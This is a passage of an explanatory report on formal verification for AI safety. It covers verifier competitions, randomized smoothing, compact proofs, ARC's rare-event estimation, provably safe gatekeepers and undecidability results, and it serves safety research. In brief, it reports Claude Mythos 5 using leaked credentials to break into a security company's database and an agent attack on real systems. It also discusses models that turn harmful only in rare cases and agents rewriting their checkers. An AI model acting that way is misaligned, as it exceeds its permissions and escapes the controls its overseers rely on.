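| Network | Parameters | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Bounded changes to some or all pixels keep the label | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 keeps the label | 123 of 200 proved, the rest undecided |
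| Two sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the right class | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate holds in every state of a bounded space | 6 proved, 6 refuted |

VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, has been available as a benchmark since 2022. The six-hour computing limit on each benchmark may partly explain why the networks have not grown since. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, but Llama 3.3 70B, the open model used in AuditBench, has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and a trillion-parameter model has about 7,000 times as many. The competition's transformers are a better comparison, because language models are also transformers, and Llama is nearly a million times larger than they are. To make these transformers tractable at all, the benchmark's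 designers used only two or three layers and replaced a standard component with one that is easier to bound.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. It may be better at them, but the designers warn that the benchmark may fail to expose a faulty verifier, because they removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

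The kind of claim these tools prove is a bigger limitation than the size of the networks. Most of the claims are about local robustness, meaning that one particular image keeps its label under small changes. Such a proof doesn't show that the network will label the next image correctly. Some claims cover the whole range of possible inputs, as in the last row of the table, but these are mainly for networks with a handful of inputs.

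The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to this report because they detect when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot, or asks for medical advice. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that reads those numbers. The designers generated rephrasings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all of them. The proof about the box is exact, but it is only a guess that the box matches the set of possible rephrasings, because one the designers didn't think of may lie outside it, and many points inside it may correspond to no sentence.

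Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this makes the networks somewhat less capable. One image classifier in the competition, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, labels 57% of ordinary test images correctly and provably keeps the right label under such changes for 35%. Even with such training, 5% of 60,000 problems across six networks remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

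Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the main track gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Alpha-beta-CROWN did so once, on a benchmark whose designers hide counterexamples. The organisers want tools eventually to output proofs that an independent program can check, which would remove most of this risk. A smaller problem is that many methods assume exact real numbers, but computers round, so an input very close to the boundary can be proved safe and still be unsafe when the network runs.

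AI help with programming may speed up progress on the tools themselves. Vibecheck, which finished just behind the winner and gave no wrong answers in the main track, is what its developers call "vibe-coded", meaning that they had AI write the code. But this help doesn't change the worst-case result of Katz and colleagues or supply the missing definitions of X and Y.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size because it only needs to run them. Its proof applies to a new classifier built from the network, not to the network itself. The new classifier makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the network on each and returns the most common label. The random noise added to each number in the input follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

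Suppose the most common label comes up with probability p_A, and no other label comes up with a probability above p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every input within a distance of

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With those two probabilities and σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16. The formula works because moving the input slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so only a limited share of the votes can change.

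Nobody knows p_A exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling, and the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/n rule puts p_A above 0.99997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 4σ. Doubling that radius at the same σ would take around five quadrillion copies. The number of copies needed therefore limits the radius in practice. A larger σ raises that limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

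A radius of 2 measures the total change to an image. VGG-16 takes images of 150,528 numbers, each from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 2 allows a change of only about 0.005 to each, or slightly more than 1/255. For text, the method needs a different kind of noise, such as deleting random words, and a different formula. It also needs a label to vote on, which a long free-form answer doesn't have.

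### Proofs that use an explanation

None of these methods requires knowing what a network's parts do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such knowledge could make a proof shorter. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of sequences. The researchers tried to prove a lower limit on accuracy over all possible sequences, not just those near one input.

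The researchers first reverse-engineered a model and found a simple algorithm, in which the model's attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. In the sequence 49, 49, 50, 49, the 50 should therefore get 3.4 shares of attention against 3 for the three 49s, or just over half.

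A proof without any of this knowledge has to run the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. That is feasible here, but each additional position multiplies the number of sequences by 64. The first shortcut relies on the head outputting a weighted average of what it copies. One example is a sequence with 50 as its largest number, 7 in last place, and 12 and 30 in the other positions. Gross and colleagues show that if the model is right on the simpler sequences that contain only 50, 7 and either 12 or 30, it must also be right on this one. So the proof never needs to consider more than three different numbers at once, however long the sequence is. It can also calculate the separate paths through the model once and reuse the results.

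The second shortcut relies on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. The proof groups all possible third numbers that are well below the maximum and assumes the worst case for the whole group, rather than checking each number separately. The table gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations for each proof and the accuracy it guarantees, averaged over the 151 models.

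| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut cuts the work about four-million-fold but lowers the proven accuracy by only a little under five percentage points. The second cuts the work by a further factor of 16 but lowers the proven accuracy by another 25 points. Across all 102 proof strategies the researchers wrote, shorter proofs gave looser bounds. Some of the shortest proved only that accuracy was at least 0.0003%, which is uninformative.

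A shortcut in a proof loosens the bound less when the explanation it relies on is more accurate. Among proofs that assume attention depends only on size, the bound tended to be tighter for models where this assumption was more accurate. A compact proof can therefore also test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use because the proof measures both how accurate and how simple an explanation is. It is a much stricter test than mean ablation because a proof must assume the unexplained parts of a model take the most damaging values, rather than their average.

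A proved accuracy of 95.3% still allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and the proof doesn't identify which ones. The guarantee is useful for judging average quality, but a single error is enough for an attack or a rare catastrophe.

### Errors that might add up

The most serious obstacle to scaling compact proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. An explanation always leaves small errors, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose an answer depends on a sum of 100 errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the total is 10. A model whose right answer leads by 5 would almost never make a mistake, but a proof of this would have to show that enough of the errors cancel.

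Something similar happened in the transformers, where the attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the product of these matrices introduced little error, but simplifying each matrix separately, which would have shortened the proof, made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one and the bound useless. The researchers suspect that many networks have no short, readable explanation for why the noise cancels. If so, compact proofs will fail for large models even when researchers understand everything about them that can be understood.

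*Evaluating Explanations* lists later papers on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), but the published demonstrations are still far from covering language models. Gross and colleagues suggest reasoning about the typical case instead of the worst case. Their funder, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in California, has made this its main project.

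### Estimates without proof

A heuristic estimate, in ARC's sense, is a calculation from the weights that treats quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. For the 100 errors above, it would give a total of about 1. It offers no guarantee, because it can be wrong if the errors do line up, but it might be more accurate than testing for the same amount of computing.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also dropped the requirement that people understand the explanation. According to *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it to predict how the network behaves on average. This differs greatly from the rest of interpretability, which aims for partial human understanding. It avoids the argument about whether a neuron has one meaning or two, since no one has to label the neurons. ARC's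 research rests on a conjecture, described in *Low probability estimation*, that whatever random sampling can estimate, some algorithm working from the network's structure can estimate at least as well.

The most important use is for rare outputs, because ordinary testing reveals little about them. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). One group searches for inputs that make the rare output likely, then corrects for the search, much as Angell and colleagues corrected for steering. The other records activations on ordinary inputs, fits a simple probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the output, even if no tested input did.

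Methods that use the model's activations did better than a constant guess, but searching for inputs did best. In two small transformers, the average error was 6.5 and 6.9 for the constant guess, 3.8 and 4.9 for the best activation method, and 2.2 and 3.2 for the best search method. This was somewhat disappointing for ARC, because searching is closer to testing than to reading the weights.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds weaknesses in both groups. For the rarest outputs, the search often finds no input that works and the estimate collapses to zero, which is the most dangerous error. The activation methods tend to overestimate instead. They assume that certain components of the activations are independent when they are only uncorrelated, and real activations contain more extreme values than the fitted distribution allows for. The paper proposes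 a method that still relies on sampling but organises it much better, by reaching the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given that the previous one was reached, and a modest number of samples is enough to estimate each stage.

ARC meanwhile turned to a simpler problem that it could analyse fully. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it. The network's weights are random and untrained, and its inputs follow a bell curve.

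The exclusive-or network shows how this is possible. If the two inputs are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, their sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √2. A known formula for the average of a ReLU over a bell curve gives 0.564 for h1 and 0.200 for h2, so the average output is 0.564 − 2·0.200, or about 0.165. The same reasoning gives the probability of rare events. The output falls below −10 only if the inputs add up to more than 12. A one-line calculation shows that this happens about once in 10¹⁷ draws, which is too rare to measure by testing.

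In a deeper network the calculation is only approximate, because a ReLU's output doesn't follow a bell curve even when its input does. Half of the values of h1, for example, are exactly zero. Wu and colleagues track the averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and a limited number of further corrections called cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. They update these numbers layer by layer until they reach the output.

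For wide networks, this method beats sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small error, it needs less computing than sampling to reach the same accuracy, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof is for activation functions simpler than the ReLU, but their experiments use ReLUs. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computing that sampling did. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the advantage is greater for rare events. With about as much computing as N test runs would take, the method sometimes came within 30% of probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, where sampling is essentially useless.

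These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has yet optimised it for real hardware, which seems fixable. Depth is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with a power of the ratio of depth to width, and that this power increases with the number of corrections they track. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a competition to improve on the algorithms. The first phase used networks of the same width but with 32 layers. With third-order corrections, the conjectured limit on the error is about 500 times higher for 32 layers than for four. In a survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant judged that methods of this kind were no longer competitive in that phase.

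The largest gap is between random networks and trained ones. The method works because the activations of a wide random network roughly follow a bell curve and depart from it in predictable ways. Training creates specific departures, which presumably contain the network's abilities, and nobody can track all possible departures at once. ARC hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which ones matter, updated after every training step. It compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, from one stage of training to the next, to be much harder. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director calls the whole programme an "ambitious bet".

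If this approach works, ARC thinks developers could catch a model that behaves well on every training input but would turn harmful in rare circumstances, and could even train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a catastrophe before one occurs. The estimate would still need a formal description of the inputs and a program that recognises the harmful output. Wu and colleagues mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where people can write both down. For a conversation with a user, the program that recognises deception would probably have to be another neural network, and someone would then have to work out how often that network is wrong.

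## Can a network be replaced or enclosed by software that is proved safe?

Proofs about networks still cover only small networks and narrow claims, so some researchers would rather prove things about ordinary software, which avoids having to prove anything about billions of weights. They could rewrite what a network has learned as a program and deploy only the program. Or they could keep the network and use a simple program to check its outputs before they take effect.

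### Learn, extract, prove

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn. Gradient descent can adjust a network's weights little by little, whereas changing one symbol of a Python program usually breaks it. But once training has found a good algorithm, Tegmark and Omohundro expect ordinary code to run it just as efficiently.

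In one proposal, AI would discover the algorithm, and people, with AI's help, would write a specification of what the code must do. AI would then produce the code and a formal proof that it meets the specification. Eventually, powerful chips would run only code that had such a proof.

People wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the code or the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker only confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, is about 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof is harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If each step offers two choices, a 40-step proof is one of about a trillion candidates. Knowing the halfway point reduces this to two searches of about a million each, and language models may be good at guessing halfway points.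 A bad guess wastes time but can't make a correct checker accept a false theorem.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call this the only path to controlling AI that is more capable than people. They argue that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find. This is true of a precisely described finite system, but a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe. The argument also doesn't show that anyone can extract the algorithms.

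### Turning small networks into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested extraction with a fully automatic method called MIPS. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state h from each step to the next:

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i), y_i = g(h_i)

Here x_i is the current item, y_i is the output, and f and g are small networks. MIPS looks for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and tries to read its hidden states as whole numbers or bits. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values can be written as 0.2 + 1.5k, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS would treat k as the stored value and search for a short formula that updates it.

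In the network that added binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits, the output and the carry. The extracted program takes the carry and the next two digits, outputs 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 when at least two are. This is the addition method children learn at school, in binary. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. They did part of the proof by hand.

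MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given example inputs and outputs and three attempts, solved 30, but missed 13 of the ones MIPS solved. MIPS's failures included adding in base 3, tracking the largest number so far, and checking whether brackets balance. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table of hidden states, so no short formula fitted it. In other tasks, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, which MIPS can't handle.

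These networks are an easy case. Michaud and colleagues dropped any task that a network failed to learn perfectly, and people already knew short programs for most of the rest. Sixteen of the tasks needed only one hidden number, and none needed more than 81. MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to strings of bits, and the number of possibilities grows from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark himself calls the adder a toy example.

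Extraction has an advantage over most interpretability because its explanation of the network needn't be faithful. If MIPS extracts a different algorithm from the one the network uses, but the resulting program is still proved to meet its specification, the program is correct anyway. An error in extraction reduces the program's ability, not its safety, provided that the specification covers everything that matters.

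Scaling this up would require an explanation complete enough to run in place of a language model, and the circuits found so far are far from complete enough. Tegmark and Omohundro think the insides of language models are "far too messy" for easy verification, which is why they want to replace the models. Whether that is possible depends on why they are messy. If the mess is a by-product of training, there may be a tidy algorithm underneath. But if using language well takes millions of facts and exceptions, the extracted program would be enormous too, and nobody could write a specification for it.

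### Checking proposals instead of the network

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that can leave the network unchanged. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

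Suppose a network controls the water flowing into a tank that holds 100 litres. The world model is

new level = old level + inflow − outflow

where the outflow is unpredictable but never negative. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. The checker allows a proposed inflow only if the old level plus the inflow is at most 100, and otherwise shuts the valve. If the tank starts at or below 100 litres, no step can take it above, and this holds for any network, even one that is trying to flood the building. But if the tank has no lid and it rains, it can still overflow. The proof would be correct about the model and wrong about the tank.

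Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that modelling the world may be easier than interpreting the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. They acknowledge that modelling the world may not be easier in every domain.

Some specifications are easy to write, such as "Nobody can log in to this computer without valid credentials", which refers only to the computer's own states. A proof of it would be valuable, but would guarantee less than it seems to. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Claude Mythos 5 used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database in 2026, so a login system that met this specification would have let it in.

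It is much harder to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their situation, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden subjects, may track harm well in ordinary use but fail once a capable system optimises against it. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it *believes* to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs, which this approach was supposed to avoid.

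Sometimes it helps to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of the network. Engineers can formally define a collision, for example, though nobody can formally define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. This works best when the outcome that matters is physical and easy to recognise.

### Is the model close enough to the world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. He argues that even with complete rules, a prover would need far better data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect.

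Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. The reply is sound, but somebody has to justify the value of ε. If the evidence is that the model has predicted well so far, the guarantee has the same limits as testing.

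Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worries that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physics is next revised. This is probably the weakest of the objections. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that current theories are extremely reliable in the conditions where computers operate, and that a specification can forbid the system from leaving those conditions. But they concede that physics is not enough, since whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells.

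The critics are most persuasive about biology. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that some of these proposals would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. How much this matters depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues list building a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easy tasks, and it is fairly easy if the specification is a fixed list of sequences. The objection applies in full to another of their proposals, a system that would reject any sequence that could be used to harm people, because it needs a model of how molecular structure causes disease.

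The defenders also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well. But the AI's own model could be another unreadable network, and people have to be able to audit the model used in a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be no model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate. They propose letting the model allow a range of behaviour and requiring a proof for every case in that range. This works for the tank's outflow, but for a chatbot the range would have to include people who misunderstand or misuse what they read, and hardly any useful advice could be proved safe.

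Their best reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so other people can dispute them and monitors can check them during use. If a sensor shows the tank filling while the valve is shut, the model is wrong, and the sensor can trigger a backup. Proof is therefore a useful layer of protection even when the model is imperfect, though it is then no longer a guarantee.

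### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The largest test of these ideas was meant to be Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA originally wanted to combine scientific world models with proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for safety guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aircraft, and for broad agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

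The programme has since changed course. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann explains that frontier AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building open tools that many AI agents can use to produce formal models and proofs. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA opened another funding round on 4 September 2026, with decisions due by 30 November.

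The programme now aims mainly to make society harder to harm, and it is less likely to show whether a gatekeeper could contain a frontier model. Neither of Ammann's reasons for this change is that gatekeepers failed technically.

### What better provers change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI could not yet verify code automatically but might soon. AI has since become much better at this. The formal-methods company Galois reports in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code can complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needs an expert to manage the project. But writing verified code is still too expensive for most production software, according to Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

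The need for proofs is also growing, because AI now writes code faster than people can carefully review it. A proof checker could keep up. Ammann cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

Verified software can be very reliable. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test, run largely with Claude, of a program that its developers had proved correct in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. In 105 million runs, the program's own code produced no memory errors. The test found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

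Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make specifications easier to get right. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a checker will accept the proof. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to spot, but one in an operating system's specification may not be. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, what people have to trust will mostly be the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme is meant to help people examine them.

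*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems return each answer with a proof that a machine can check. This suits answers whose correctness people can define formally, such as theorems or programs. It helps little with advice about a medical decision or a business plan.

The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verifying software but denies that verified software can replace work on the safety of AI itself, partly because narrow verified tools can't compete with generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most of the cost comes once, in developing specifications and tools, and that later systems would be cheaper to verify. That may persuade developers of power grids or aircraft controls, where good specifications are possible, but a company that sells a general assistant would first need a specification for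 it.

Provable inference, another recent use of proof, is meant to show which model produced an output. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes a commitment by Anthropic to develop a prototype that would "sign" a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to it. An auditor could then confirm that the developer had deployed the model that outsiders evaluated, and not a modified version. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) address a commercial version of the problem, in which a hosting company charges for a large model and secretly runs a cheaper one. They consider zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private data, still infeasible for large models, and derive weaker forms of assurance from methods for running models privately. Signing outputs would not show whether they are honest, since a deceptive answer from the right model would also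 carry a valid signature.

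## What does theory say cannot be verified?

Several papers argue that no algorithm can verify advanced AI, in which case better provers would not help. The theorems behind these arguments are mostly old and well established. The dispute is over whether the systems people build meet the theorems' assumptions.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the program has it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never produces harmful output" is such a property, provided that someone can define harmful output. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which a computer can easily check.

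The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. A perfect harm detector would make such an algorithm possible. For any program and input, we could write a new program that runs the first one with its output hidden and prints something harmful if it stops. The new program is harmful exactly when the first one stops, so the detector would solve the halting problem.

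This rules out a detector that is right about every program, but not a proof about a particular program, a detector that sometimes returns "don't know", or one that rejects every harmful program along with some harmless ones. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a stronger conclusion from related theorems by Turing and Kurt Gödel, that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably, but this doesn't follow from the theorems. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program on a laptop will stop, but people can prove what a given sorting program will do, and a laptop with no network connection won't send email whatever program it runs.

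### One pass through a network

Rice's theorem doesn't strictly cover a single pass through a network. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a pass consists of a fixed number of simple operations, so it always stops. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs. A computer could in principle run the network on all of them and check each output with a "judge" program. The problem is therefore decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer.

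That algorithm is useless for a language model. With 100,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 positions, there are 10^5000 possible inputs. A machine that had checked 10^18 inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^35. Melo and colleagues suggest checking each region in which a network is linear instead of each input, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

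In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) worked out the boundary between what can and cannot be verified for transformer encoders, which read a whole text and produce a single output, such as "spam" or "not spam". They asked whether an algorithm can decide if any text makes a given encoder output 1, meaning that the encoder accepts the text. Many checks reduce to this question. For example, to verify that an encoder accepts only texts in which every key has a value after it, one checks whether it accepts any text in which a key has no value after it.

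The question is undecidable if texts can be any length and the encoder's numbers can be arbitrarily precise. It remains undecidable even if the precision grows only slowly with the length of the text. It becomes decidable if the length is limited or if every number has a fixed number of bits, as it does in deployed models.

A decidable problem can still be very hard to solve. With a limit on length, this one is NP-complete at best, like verifying ReLU networks. Sälzer and colleagues show that with fixed-precision numbers and no limit on length, it is at least as hard as the hardest problems in the class NEXPTIME, which provably have no method that is always fast. Like Rice's theorem, these results apply only to methods that must always give a correct answer.

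### Agents and systems that change themselves

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, taking actions and receiving their results. Each pass of the model finishes, but the loop may run forever. If the agent can also write files and read them back, it resembles a processor with a memory, and with unlimited memory such a machine could run any program. Rice's theorem would then apply to the whole system, even though it doesn't apply to a single pass of the model.

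Melo and colleagues would restore decidability by making every system stop, for example with a counter that ends its loop after a fixed number of steps. They concede that decidability alone has little practical value, because a system with one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, too many to check. They want designs that need only about 2^80 checks. A limit on steps is sensible for other reasons too, but an agent can do harm long before it reaches the limit. Claude Mythos 5's attack on real systems took fewer than 2,000 actions.

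Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replied to their paper in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that an algorithm can decide whether one fixed, finite system has a given property, though sometimes only with an infeasible amount of computation. But he argues that a guarantee for a general AI would have to cover every finite configuration it might later take on. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure.

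Gumbau Mezquita's main result concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose a rule turns each program into its successor and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule preserves its safety. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "stays as safe as it was". He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

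The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because there may be a proof for the program that matters even if no algorithm works for every program. For example, the network that fills the water tank could adopt a new strategy every night forever, and the fixed checker would still keep the tank from overflowing. The guarantee requires only that the network can't rewrite the checker. Ensuring this is a serious computer security problem, though not an undecidable one, when an agent has access to its own code and to other computers.

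Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would have to be just as general and would itself need a supervisor. This objection is fair if the supervisor must judge any system unaided, but weaker if the first AI has to supply a proof, which a short program can check.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

The search for explanations also has limits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined many questions that researchers ask about circuits and worked out which ones a computer can answer quickly for every multi-layer perceptron.

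One of these questions is whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. This question is NP-hard, so any method that always answers it correctly is probably slow on some networks. The number of possible circuits doesn't prove this by itself. There are about 3 × 10^28 ways to choose 26 attention heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small, for example, but a clever method might avoid trying most of them.

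Many of the questions remain hard even when the network has few layers. Many also remain hard if researchers accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest, or an algorithm that is right only with high probability.

Finding a circuit that matches the network on all inputs is harder still. Anyone can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on all inputs is itself a difficult verification problem. Even in the exclusive-or network, a circuit can match on some inputs and fail on another: h1 alone is right on every input except (1, 1). Adolfi and colleagues think this difference between matching on some inputs and matching on all helps explain why circuits that look faithful in experiments turn out not to be faithful in general.

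Some more modest problems can be solved quickly. One is finding a circuit that works on a given input, along with one neuron it can't do without, when the circuit may contain any number of unnecessary neurons. A researcher can do this with a binary search, starting by listing the neurons and removing the first half. If the output stays the same, the researcher removes half of the remaining neurons, and if it changes, they restore half of the neurons just removed. Each test halves the range in which the output first breaks, so a network with 1.6 million neurons needs about 21 tests. The researcher learns where to intervene but doesn't get a compact explanation.

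These hardness results are about the worst case, and the networks that make a problem hard may be very different from trained ones. Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about trained networks to assume they are easy. They also cite experiments in which existing methods disagree with one another or find circuits that don't behave like the model. This is only weak evidence that trained networks are hard, since the methods may be poor. Verifying ReLU networks is also hard in the worst case, yet modern tools settled every one of the aircraft problems in minutes. The hardness results are a good reason to distrust any claim that a tool always finds the smallest circuit, but they don't show that useful circuits are too hard to find.

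### Several explanations for one network

Suppose a search does find a circuit that passes every test. Another circuit, which works differently, may pass them too. To see how, add two neurons to the exclusive-or network, h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h4 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and let the output be

y = (h1 − 2·h2) + (h3 + h4)

where any output above 0.5 counts as "yes". The first pair of neurons computes "at least one input is 1, but not both". The second computes "one input is larger than the other". The table gives the output of each pair alone and of the whole network.

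| Input | First pair | Second pair | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 0) | −2 | 4 | 2 |

Either pair alone gives the right answer on all four ordinary inputs, so a researcher who found only one could present it as the explanation, with a perfect score for faithfulness. But the first pair gives the wrong answer on (4, 0), and the second gives the wrong answer on (0.5, 0.5).

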